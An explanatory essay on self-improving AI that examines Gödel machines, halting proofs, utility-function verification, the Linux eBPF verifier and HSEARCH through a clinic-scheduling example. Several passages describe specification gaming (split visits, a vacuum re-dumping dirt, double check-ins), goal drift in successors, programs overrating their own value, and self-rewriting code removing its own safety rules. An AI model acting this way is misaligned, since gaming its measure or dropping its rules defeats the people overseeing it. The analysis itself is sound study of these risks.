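# Self-improving AI without halting proofs or verified utility functions: what is lost and what is assumed

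## What a self-improving program would have to prove

Self-improving AI is AI that changes itself to work better. It may change its code, its weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) or its training procedure, or it may build a replacement for the whole system. Any such change is called self-modification, and the resulting system is called the successor. If the successor is also better at self-modification, one improvement can lead to the next with less and less human work in between.

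A system that rewrites itself can break itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that guards against this by rewriting its code only after finding a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. Most self-improving systems that people have built skip the proof. They test the new version, cut off runs that take too long, compare scores and keep what works. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the proof would have guaranteed. A proof that a change is good would have to establish several separate claims, at least one of which nobody can prove.

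An example helps to keep them apart. A clinic has a program that books appointments. Every evening, its planning routine makes a timetable from the list of patients and the doctors' free hours. Now and then the program generates a new planning routine and runs some check on it. If the new routine passes, the program deletes the old one and uses the new one from then on. The planning routine contains the rule for scoring timetables, which the program also uses to judge the next candidate. A replacement can therefore bring its own scoring rule with it.

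### What counts as a proof

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows to turn inputs into outputs. Because the instructions are exact, one can prove theorems about a program, just as one can about triangles or whole numbers. *Formal Proof* (Harrison, 2008) defines a formal proof as a proof written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed repertoire of steps. Such a proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by one of a few inference rules. The last statement is the theorem. The axioms and rules together make up a formal system.

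Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one takes no insight. A program called a proof checker confirms that every line is an axiom or a legal step. A proof gate is a rule that admits a self-modification only with a formal proof of some stated property. Its appeal is that the clinic does not have to trust whatever produced the new routine, because a valid proof establishes the property even if the generator is buggy or random. The clinic does have to trust the checker, so designers keep its core small. *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* gives the example of HOL Light, whose core has fewer than 500 lines of code, few enough for people to check by hand.

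The usual alternative to a proof is a test gate, which accepts a change if it scores well on trials. If a clinic tests a new routine on patient lists from thirty past evenings, it learns how the routine handles those thirty lists, whereas a proof can cover every list the clinic could ever enter.

It can do so only if the formal system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every statement is derivable in an inconsistent system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. If the clinic's gate relied on such a system, a valid proof would exist for any replacement, including one that wipes the patient list.

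Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A system is sound only if everything it proves is true. Suppose the axioms describe a clinic with five doctors, but one of them retired last month. The axioms don't contradict each other, so the system is consistent. It will still produce a valid proof that tomorrow's timetable gives every patient a doctor, even though some patients won't be seen.

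### Whether the new routine ever stops

The first thing to check about a new routine is whether it returns a timetable at all. If it runs forever, the clinic opens in the morning without a timetable, and the old routine is gone. No single procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program would finish, a task known as the halting problem.

Suppose the procedure existed. We could then use it to build a program q that takes another program p as input. q runs the procedure to check whether p would stop when given its own text. If p would stop, q loops forever; otherwise, q stops. When q is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly if it does not stop. This is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

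Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the familiar proof in that paper, where the machines are designed to run forever. Turing did prove that closely related questions have no general solution, and the halting result follows easily from one of them, so Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give him qualified credit. The familiar proof appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

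The result rules out a single procedure that works for all programs (Rice's theorem extends it to nearly every other question about what programs do). It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular routine stops. Suppose the clinic's candidate starts from some timetable, swaps two appointments whenever the swap raises the score, and stops when no swap helps. Every swap raises the score, so the routine never returns to an earlier timetable, and because there are only finitely many timetables, it must eventually stop. This argument is a halting proof, which shows that a program finishes on every permitted input.

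The halting proof is also nearly useless to the clinic. Twenty patients can fill twenty slots in about 2.4 quintillion ways, and a program that checked a million of them every second would need about 77,000 years to check them all. Nobody expects the swapping routine to take that long, but the halting proof does not rule it out. To know that the timetable will be ready by morning, the clinic needs a proof of a time bound, which requires an extra fact. If the score is always a whole number from 0 to 500, each swap adds at least one point, so there can be at most 500 swaps. Twenty appointments make 190 pairs, so the routine tests fewer than 100,000 possible swaps before it stops.

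A routine that stops, even quickly, can still give a wrong answer. For example, it could instantly return an empty timetable. The swapping routine may stop at a timetable that no single swap can improve but that is still far from the best one. Conversely, a routine that keeps shuffling until it finds a timetable without clashes never returns a wrong answer, but it will run forever on a day with too few doctors.

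Halting claims also show why soundness matters more than consistency here. To claim that a routine stops is to claim that there is some step at which it stops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consistency alone does not guarantee that a formal system proves no false statements of this form. A consistent system can therefore prove that a routine stops when it never does. No contradiction comes to light, because however long the routine has run, the claimed stopping point could still lie ahead.

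### What "verifying the utility function" can mean

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, and the system's task is to make that number as large as possible. Because outcomes are uncertain, the system usually compares options by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. Let the clinic's utility be the number of appointments that patients keep. Verifying utility when the planning routine changes could mean at least three different things, and it is easy to mistake a proof of one for a proof of another.

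The improvement check verifies that a change raises expected utility under a fixed utility function. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version, in which U(s) is the average score of system s over a declared distribution of test cases. A candidate c improves on s only if U(c) − U(s) is greater than zero, so a tie fails. The paper notes that this is narrower than the comparison in Schmidhuber's design, which covers the system's whole future, including later rewrites. For the clinic, the narrow version establishes that the new routine plans better on the declared kind of patient list, but not what happens the next time the routine changes.

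The goal-preservation check addresses that gap by verifying that the successor pursues the same utility function as its predecessor. A candidate might be faster because it counts appointments booked instead of appointments kept, a figure that is available immediately. At first it does better even by the old measure, because it fills more hours and more patients turn up, so it passes the improvement check. But bookings now decide which replacements are accepted, and a later routine that books every unreliable patient three times will score very well. An improvement check that looked far enough ahead could catch this, since the triple bookings would eventually show up as a loss under the original function, but making such a forecast would be difficult. Conversely, a replacement with exactly the old scoring rule and a bug in its search preserves the goal but makes the timetables worse.

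Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. On this view, a system that compares futures by its present utility function has a reason to avoid creating a successor with a different aim, because that successor will usually lead to futures that score badly on that function. This may well be right about what such systems would try to do, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a particular successor has the same aim. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) took up that problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, with similar goals, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor.

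Another check, the specification check, assesses whether the utility function is the one people wanted. Suppose a new routine splits every long visit into two short ones. Patients keep more appointments, so the change is an improvement by the scoring rule, and the rule itself hasn't changed, so the goal is intact. But patients who needed one long visit now travel to the clinic twice for the same treatment. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is meant to clean up as much dirt as possible, and empties its container onto the floor so that it can clean up the same dirt again.

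They separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A verification theorem, in their account, shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. In the retired doctor example, φ is false. In the split visits example, the problem is ψ itself, and a proof can't detect it because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare ψ against. A proof gate that worked perfectly would still let the split visits through. Here, systems with proofs and systems with tests both depend on people noticing that they asked for the wrong thing.

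### Small errors over many changes

Where proof is possible, one reason to prefer it to a good test is that a self-improving system makes many changes, and the risk of a harmful one accumulates. A check that is right 99.9% of the time is probably enough for a single change. But if each change has a probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability that none of n changes is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, the chance of no harm is about 90% after a hundred changes, about 37% after a thousand, and roughly 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. To keep a 99% chance of no harm over a thousand changes, p would have to be about one in 100,000. A program that replaced its routine every night would make a thousand changes in under three years, and an automated research system could be much quicker.

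It is doubtful that the changes are independent, as this calculation assumes. The same evaluator (the code, data and scoring rule that determine whether a change is admitted) checks every candidate, so one flaw in it can let in many similar mistakes. Suppose each of the thousand changes has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If they are either all harmful or all harmless, the chance of no harm is 99.9%. If no two can be harmful together, at least one is certain to be harmful. The rate may also not stay constant, since a harmful change can damage the evaluator that checks the next one.

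An error rate above zero does not have to end in failure, because the permitted error can shrink from one attempt to the next, as Wu and colleagues point out. They set an error budget, δ, which caps the probability of ever making a false acceptance, meaning accepting a change that does not improve the system by the stated measure. If attempt number k is allowed an error probability of δ/[k(k + 1)], these probabilities add up to no more than δ however long the process runs. With a cap of 5%, the first attempt may err with probability 2.5%, the second with 0.83% and the hundredth with about 0.0005%. The bound comes from adding the probabilities, so it holds even if the attempts are not independent. It does require each test to be statistically valid given everything that came before, and an evaluator that the changes cannot affect. The clinic's program would not qualify, because its scoring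 rule is inside the replaceable part.

*Gödel Agent (2024)* describes an early self-modifying agent that works without proofs, and its results give some idea of the error rates without any such control. In 100 trials on a set of mathematics problems, performance dropped temporarily in 92% and the agent stopped unexpectedly in 4%, typically after it had altered the module that makes its improvements. In 14% it finished worse than it had started. These are rates per trial, with many changes in each, so they cannot go into the formula above. The agent could often recover by going back to an earlier version, but all three rates are still far above one in a thousand.

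A proposal for self-improving AI may offer a proof that the new code halts but nothing about its goals, or statistical evidence of improvement on a measure that nobody has examined. So we should ask which of these guarantees each proposal gives up and what it then assumes.

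## The Gödel machine: changing code only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must pass a proof gate before it rewrites any part of its own software, including the part that approves rewrites. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The machine is similarly self-referential because its proofs are about the program that searches for them. The proof gate is a broad version of the improvement check, and because the design has no other gate, it relies on this one for everything other checks would cover.

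### The parts of the machine

The hardware runs in discrete steps, from t = 1 to the end of its lifetime at t = T. The state s(t) is everything in the machine's memory at step t, including a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the software. Env(t) is the state of the outside world. At each step, a fixed rule determines the machine's next state from s(t) and Env(t).

The software starts with two parts that run side by side. The problem solver does the useful work and can be any existing program, such as the planning routine in the clinic. The proof searcher looks for improvements to any part of the software, including the proof searcher itself.

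Some of the inputs are rewards, which are numbers. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r(τ) is the reward at step τ, and E is the expected value given the present state of the machine and the world. Because the sum runs to the end of the machine's lifetime, a change that increases reward today but reduces it by more next year gets a low value. Schmidhuber also allows other functions, such as worst-case reward, as long as someone can write them down formally.

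To prove anything about this total, the machine needs axioms, which its designer supplies at the start. They cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the state
- rewards and costs, such as which inputs count as a reward and how much time a calculation uses
- the environment, for instance how often patients miss their appointments
- the initial contents of the memory, including the software itself
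- the utility function
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation

Software can contain a full description of itself, though this may seem circular, because a program can print its own text.

The proof searcher tries small programs that write proofs, and divides the available time among them. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying an inference rule to earlier lines. No instruction can add an invalid step, so checking a finished proof is trivial. One unusual instruction copies part of the machine's current memory into the proof as a theorem with a time stamp. Schmidhuber included it because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it will output.

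### The target theorem

Along with each proof, the searcher produces a candidate rewrite called switchprog. This is a program that can overwrite everything in memory except a few parts that the hardware reserves for itself, such as the clock and the input. A single bit, the switchbit, is normally 0. If it is 1 at step t₁, switchprog takes over. The searcher needs a proof of the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

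The left side is the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life if switchprog takes over at step t₁, and the right side is the expected reward if the present software carries on. Step t₁ must be slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching both take time. If the proof is ready too late, the machine does not switch.

If the present software keeps running, it also keeps searching for improvements, which makes the right-hand side larger than the value of the old routine alone. Suppose the clinic's program has 1,000 working days left and earns one point for every appointment a patient keeps. The current routine earns 15 points a day, or 15,000 if nothing ever changes. But if the search would find a routine worth 18 points a day after 100 days, keeping the present software is worth 15 × 100 + 18 × 900 = 17,700 points.

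Today the searcher has a candidate worth 16 points a day. One version of the rewrite erases the proof searcher to free up memory, so the clinic stays at 16 points a day for good and earns 16,000. That is more than the old routine would earn alone, but less than the 17,700 it would earn with the search still running, so the target theorem is false and a sound system cannot prove it. Another version keeps the searcher, which still finds the better routine after 100 days. It earns 16 × 100 + 18 × 900 = 17,800 points, so the target theorem is true by a margin of 100 points (ignoring the time that switching takes).

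Suppose the new routine uses so much computing time that the search takes 150 days instead of 100. The total is then 16 × 150 + 18 × 850 = 17,700, which is a tie, so the strict inequality fails. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine change itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. With that version, the clinic could accept the tie.

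A real machine would not have the information that an 18-point routine was 100 days away, but the proof only has to establish which side of the comparison is larger. If a rewrite adds a point a day and provably leaves the later search unaffected, the machine can prove that switching is better without forecasting what the search will find. Schmidhuber gives the similar example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to carry out.

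### Why an accepted rewrite beats waiting

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem assumes a formal utility function and consistent axioms. It states that carrying out a rewrite that has passed the gate is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The proof takes only a few lines. If the switchbit stays at 0, the present software and its proof searcher keep running, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of every alternative that the searcher might later find and adopt. The machine switches only after proving that the left-hand side is larger, so switching is worth more than waiting if what the machine has proved is true.

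In the theorem, "globally optimal" means that switching now is better than what this particular machine would achieve by waiting, given its axioms, resources and initial searcher. The new software need not be the best that anyone could write. In the example, the clinic is right to adopt a 16-point routine although an 18-point routine exists, because it can collect the extra point while it keeps looking.

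The same reasoning is meant to cover later self-changes. The first rewrite may replace the proof searcher, and the new software could then damage the machine. Any damage before step T lowers the total reward, which counts against the first rewrite. Suppose a version of the 16-point rewrite also loosens the gate, and on day 50 the loose gate lets in a routine worth 5 points a day. The total is 16 × 50 + 5 × 950 = 5,550 points, far below 17,700. Schmidhuber concludes that a proof for one change automatically covers all the later changes which that change affects, so the machine needs no further proof about improvements to its own method of self-improvement.

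The one proof has to cover the behaviour of a successor that will itself act on proofs. This is difficult because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

The argument for the theorem also requires the proved inequality to be true. Consistency does not guarantee this, just as it does not guarantee that proved halting claims are true. Schmidhuber argues that a consistent system could not prove the rewrite was the best choice if it were not. But proving a false statement leads to a contradiction only if the system can also prove the statement's negation. It can do so when a finite calculation from known starting values would settle the question. The expected lifetime reward of a machine in a partly unknown world usually cannot be calculated this way.

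Even a correct calculation applies only to the world the axioms describe. If the axioms still list the retired doctor as working, the machine can prove that giving her ten patients a day is an improvement. The clinic can trust the conclusion only if the axioms are true of the actual hardware, patients and rewards.

Real hardware is also subject to errors. Schmidhuber suggests extending the machine's probability calculations to its own hardware, so that each theorem holds only with a certain probability. This is more realistic, but every accepted change then carries some risk of error, and those risks add up over many changes, as they do with tests.

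### Halting, goals and the choice of utility function

The Gödel machine does not require a separate halting proof, because failing to halt already lowers a rewrite's score. If a new planning routine never returns a timetable, patients keep no appointments, and the rewrite earns 0 points, compared with 17,700. A routine that earns 16 points a day for 200 days and then hangs permanently earns 3,200 points in total.

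The machine still has to do work similar to a halting proof, though. To prove that a routine will earn 16 points a day, it has to show that the timetable will usually be ready by morning, which is close to proving a time bound. Because the timetable only has to be ready usually, a rewrite can pass even if it sometimes fails to stop, provided that the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. This is a weaker guarantee than a halting proof for a routine that must never hang, such as one that controls a ventilator.

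The Gödel machine also has no separate goal-preservation check. It may replace its own utility function if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. One objection is that it could adopt a bogus function that gives it enormous rewards in the near future. Schmidhuber replies that the machine evaluates the change using its present function, under which imaginary rewards are worth nothing. The clinic's switch from counting appointments kept to counting appointments booked would fail for the same reason, as long as the axioms were good enough to predict the triple bookings. A new function could pass if, for example, it was much faster to compute and led to the same timetables.

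The machine can also delete its proof searcher, under the same conditions as its other code. Schmidhuber describes an environment where this may happen because the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as quickly as possible, so any time spent on proofs is wasted. After the deletion, the machine relies entirely on its last proof and the axioms used in it. If the environment then changes in a way the axioms had ruled out, the machine may have no means of adapting.

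Nothing in the design checks whether the utility function is the right one. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes it as user-defined, so checking it is left to the user. In one of the paper's example reward axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain part of the input reads "11", whatever the cause. If the clinic's points came from a check-in screen in the waiting room, a routine that led patients to check in twice could be adopted with a valid proof.

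### The price of insisting on proof

A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. The axioms may be too weak, or the proof may exist but need more time or memory than the machine has. Suppose the clinic tries out a routine for a year and patients keep more appointments. The machine can use that record in its proofs as an observation, but to prove anything about next year from it, the machine also needs an axiom that links the two years, for instance that patients' habits change slowly. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any target theorem. It would then always keep its initial problem solver and also spend computing time on a useless search.

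Schmidhuber thinks these limits should not worry us, because people cannot do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. People could not prove such a rewrite useful, but they often adopt unproven changes because the changes did well in trials. An earlier method from his group did something similar. It kept the self-modifications that had led to faster reward over the system's lifetime and undid the others.

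His argument about the limits of testing is more convincing. A machine with a single life cannot compare two lifelong policies by trying them, because the first trial would take its whole life. If the axioms are good enough, a proof can compare the two in advance.

Finding the proofs is also slow. Schmidhuber shows that if some proof-writing program would find a proof in n steps, the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of n steps. But the constant can be enormous, because it grows with the inverse of the program's initial probability in the search. With ten instructions to choose from, a program of twenty instructions might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If it needed 1,000 steps on its own, the search could take around 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second.

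Earlier theoretical designs had similar constants, which Schmidhuber puts at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and their proof searchers were fixed. He made the Gödel machine's searcher rewritable so that the machine could reduce such constants, but it still has to use the original, slow searcher to find the first proof that justifies a rewrite.

Small rewrites often need shorter proofs than total ones, which makes the search easier. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should leave now and settle the details on the way. A designer can also make the search easier by adding useful theorems to the axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to derive them, but one false addition makes the system unsound. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add.

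### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, tried to turn the design into working software. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) discussed how to do this in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*. When Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described the implementation as ongoing work.

By then, Steunebrink considered one technical problem solved, namely how a running program can inspect and change itself at a moment it chooses. He had built Sleight, a virtual machine (a program that runs other programs in a controlled setting). Programs on Sleight can read and alter their own code, their variables and the record of what they are doing. Sleight divides their work into tiny blocks, and a program can interrupt itself or another program between blocks. On an average desktop computer,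 this allowed about 50 million chances to interrupt per second. A program could easily cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine.

This gave the machine the means to rewrite itself, but the part that requires a proof before each rewrite was still missing. Steunebrink was working on a formal description of how Sleight executes programs, which would serve as the hardware axioms. He named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work. They commonly assume that what they reason about doesn't change during the proof, whereas a Gödel machine has to prove theorems about running code that includes the prover itself.

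Steunebrink was not too optimistic that people could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for results. He thought they might have to spend a lot of time interacting with such systems, testing them occasionally and correcting them when necessary, much as they do with children. He was also working on a different architecture meant to grow gradually from a small initial program.

A complete Gödel machine still does not seem to exist. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) calls theoretically complete designs of this kind notoriously difficult to implement. According to the review, practical systems have replaced formal proof with statistical estimates or benchmark scores. Some have kept the name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests its changes instead of proving them.

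### Carrying the guarantee over to other programs

Zhang and colleagues also extend Schmidhuber's optimality theorem to another class of programs. The extended theorem does not cover large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, though the paper's title might suggest that it does.

They want to know when self-improvement can continue indefinitely instead of stalling. They conjecture that a system needs a description of itself complete enough for it to simulate its own operation and modify itself accordingly, a requirement they call the introspection threshold. To make this precise, they define a program that reads its own source code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version as its successor. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

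To apply Schmidhuber's guarantee, Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluator with a proof checker, which accepts a rewrite only if the simulation has produced a valid proof of the target theorem before its deadline. They also replace the component that writes modifications with a proof searcher. They then prove that the resulting program makes the same rewrites in the same order as a corresponding Gödel machine and behaves identically between rewrites, so the optimality theorem applies to it too. This is hardly surprising, since the replacements in effect turn the program into a Gödel machine that runs in stages.

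The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, that the utility function can be written formally, and that rewards come from outside the program, which cannot rewrite them. The proof also has the same gap as Schmidhuber's argument, because it relies on consistency to conclude that a proved comparison is true.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that current language models meet these conditions. They review experiments on how well models know and predict their own behaviour, and find only partial and unreliable self-knowledge. They know of no established evidence that a deployed model can read and control its own weights. The Gödel Agent rewrites the code around a language model but not the model itself, so its self-modification is also incomplete. Even full access to the weights would not provide the Gödel machine's guarantee, which comes from requiring a proof before each change.

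In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues write that a program of this kind inevitably gives up global optimality and can only approach it as the simulation gets longer. This appears to contradict the theorem in their appendix, unless the discussion is about programs that judge a rewrite by simulating it for a limited time and the theorem is about programs that require a proof covering the whole lifetime. On that reading, the paper gives no optimality guarantee for a language model system that evaluates its changes by trying them out.

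Zhang and colleagues also conclude that if a program can rewrite all of its source code, including the evaluator, no safety rule in that code is permanently fixed. This applies to the original Gödel machine. To preserve a rule unconditionally, designers have to enforce it from outside, with hardware or institutions that the program cannot modify. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows only that the program could remove the rule. A machine that requires a proof before each change would remove the rule only if it could prove that doing so raised expected utility, which depends on the axioms and utility function its designers chose.

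## Halting proofs and the time limits that replace them

In the Gödel machine, any assurance that new code finishes comes as a by-product of a much larger proof about lifetime reward. Proving only that a program finishes is usually far easier. The standard method is to find a quantity that decreases on every pass through a loop and cannot decrease forever.

### A quantity that runs out

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, a and b, is a short loop. As long as b is not zero, the loop replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder from dividing a by b. When b reaches zero, a is the answer. Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6.

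We can prove that this always stops by looking only at b. A remainder is never negative and is always smaller than the number we divided by, so b falls by at least 1 in every round but never goes below zero. The loop must therefore end. The proof also gives a time bound, because the number of rounds cannot exceed the starting value of b. Here the bound is 18 rounds, and the loop takes three. Computer scientists call a quantity like b a ranking function.

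The quantity must be one that cannot fall forever. Suppose a routine halves the distance to a perfect timetable in every round and stops when the distance is zero. The distance falls every round, from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on, but it never reaches zero, so the routine never stops.

Some loops need a ranking function made of several numbers. For example, the clinic's routine might work through a list of booking requests. It books a single request and removes it, but it replaces a family request with a single request for each member. The list can get longer, so its length can't be the ranking function. The routine can instead be ranked by a pair of numbers, the count of family requests followed by the count of single requests, with pairs compared in dictionary order. Two family requests give (2, 0), then perhaps (1, 5), then (1, 4). Every step moves to an earlier pair, and pairs of whole numbers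 cannot do this forever, so the routine stops. But this proof gives no time bound, because it allows a family of any size. If no family has more than six members, each family request takes at most seven steps.

No general method can find these quantities, even for tiny programs. For example, one short program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and repeats until it reaches 1. Mathematicians spent decades trying to prove that this program always stops. A gate that required a halting proof would have rejected it all that time, even if it does always stop.

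### Code that Linux refuses to run

Linux has a gate of this kind, the eBPF verifier. eBPF lets users load small programs into the running kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. Linux introduced eBPF in kernel 3.18 in December 2014, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024). These programs run as machine code inside the kernel, where an endless loop could freeze the whole computer, so the verifier examines each program before it loads. Under the rules in *Verifier* (eBPF Docs), a program must finish within a reasonable time and must not read arbitrary memory or deadlock the kernel.

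The Linux kernel's BPF verifier checks a program without running it and tracks the possible values of each variable. If a value is between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier follows one branch with the range 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30. It rejects the program if it has to examine more than a million instructions across all branches. Programs from unprivileged users are also limited to 4,096 instructions, according to the kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*.

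At first, the verifier rejected every loop, since code that only moves forward must end. It has accepted some loops since kernel 5.3 in 2019, as the Linux news site LWN recounts. It checks them by simulating each round from each possible starting state, rather than by looking for a ranking function. A loop of 100 rounds with 20 instructions in each uses up at least 2,000 of the million instructions allowed. If the number of rounds depends on the length of a network packet, the verifier may have to follow 65,535 rounds and reach that limit. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* recommends capping such a loop at a smaller number, such as 100.

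A refused program may still be one that would have halted. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) gives an example from a recent kernel, Linux 7.1-rc1. In the experiments, the verifier explored a path that could never run. Its work grew in proportion to the number of rounds in a loop, and exponentially with the size of a tree of branching decisions, until it hit the limit. After ten instructions, a modified verifier recognised that the path could never run, whatever the size of the loop or tree.

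Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, proposed a method closer to a ranking argument. If a counter starts at i₀ and rises by s each round until it reaches N, the loop has about (N − i₀)/s rounds, which the verifier can calculate without simulating them. Zingerman tried a prototype on 6,705 programs, including 382 for which the verifier had to check more than 10,000 instructions. The prototype cut this work by more than half for 89 of them. But it refused 38 programs that had passed before, so it is not ready to replace the existing method.

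Programmers who need longer loops can let the kernel control the repetition. A kernel function called bpf_loop runs code up to about 8 million times and always stops, so the verifier does not need to check each round. *bpf: Introduce may_goto instruction* added another option, an instruction that does nothing until the kernel has to end the loop. The kernel currently uses a hidden counter to decide when to do this. The counter is a time limit, but it also makes the halting proof trivial, because the number of rounds left is a ranking function for any loop.

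The guarantee can still be weak, because a program with two nested loops of 100,000 iterations each can pass the verifier even though its inner code runs ten billion times. If the kernel starts that program whenever it switches between tasks, the computer can freeze. According to the announcement of *When BPF programs need to die*, a talk at the 2023 Linux Plumbers Conference, people had already shown that bpf_loop could stall the kernel.

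The verifier may also be wrong. Jia, Sahu and colleagues argue in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* that it has become a liability, partly because its complexity has led to bugs and vulnerabilities. The verifier is much larger than the core of a proof checker like HOL Light and is hard to check by hand.

### Searching for programs with proved time bounds

A self-improving system might want to know how fast a program is before relying on it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, built a general problem solver around this idea, which Schmidhuber calls HSEARCH. The user supplies an exact description of the problem, such as a program that gives the right answers but is very slow. HSEARCH then runs three routines side by side:

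- A proof routine, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all proofs in order of length. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answers as the user's program and takes at most t(x) steps on any input x. It adds each such program and its time bound to a list.
- A comparison routine, also with 10%, calculates t(x) for the present input and picks the program with the lowest bound.
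- An execution routine, with the remaining 80%, runs the current favourite for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one run finishes and gives the answer.

Even with proved bounds, the execution routine cuts its runs short, because the proof routine may be about to find a faster program. Hutter proves that for any program p with a proof of this kind, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

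where d and c depend on p but not on the input. Suppose the user knows a method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers in about 2n³ steps, and there is an undiscovered method that provably takes about n² log n. For large enough tables, HSEARCH would come within about a factor of five of the undiscovered method.

The difficulty lies in "large enough", because the constant c contains the factor 2 to the power ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, this factor is more than 10³⁰¹. HSEARCH also ignores any program without a proof, however fast it is. Hutter did this partly to avoid the known obstacle that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. He adds that his theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems, and most of what people want from an AI system is poorly specified.

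Hutter also designed an agent with limits of this kind, called AIXI(t,l). It is based on AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable way the world might respond and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing time. AIXI(t,l) considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its own expected future reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

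A program that always gave itself an enormous rating would win every time. To exclude such programs, Hutter requires a proof of limited length that the program never rates itself above its true expected reward under the model. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls a program that never overrates itself in this way a valid approximation. The time per decision needs no separate proof, because the agent can count steps and stop the program after t steps.

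An ideal agent would take t steps per decision and be at least as intelligent as any other agent that takes t steps. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, such an agent may not exist, and a realistic goal is an agent that needs some constant multiple of t. For AIXI(t,l), this constant is about 2 to the power l. With programs of up to 100 bits, each decision takes about 10³⁰ times t steps, in addition to the initial search through proofs.

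### Dividing up time without knowing what will stop

The Gödel machine's original proof searcher also has to run programs that may never halt, but Schmidhuber does not require halting proofs or time bounds for them. Each proof-writing program w has an initial probability P(w). In phase i of the search, the searcher runs every program whose probability is at least 1/2ⁱ for at most 2ⁱ · P(w) steps. It undoes each program's changes to scratch memory before running the next one.

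Suppose a program with probability 1/8 needs 1,000 steps to write a useful proof. It first runs in phase 3, for one step, and its limit doubles with each phase until it reaches 1,024 steps in phase 13, when the program finishes. The programs' probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and all 13 phases together take fewer than 16,384 steps (not counting the work of undoing them). A program that loops forever uses up its share of each phase but cannot delay the others further.

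This works well because an interrupted program has changed nothing except its scratch memory, which the searcher can restore. If a program finishes a proof, the proof is valid no matter how the program found it. Most programs that a self-improving system might run don't have these advantages.

### What a time limit loses

Suppose the clinic stops every planning routine after an hour. A routine that would have produced an excellent timetable after 61 minutes then looks the same as one stuck in a loop. Doubling the limit would let the slow routine finish, but no limit, however long, can show that the other will never finish. If the clinic uses such trials to select replacements, it will also favour quick routines over slower ones that produce better timetables.

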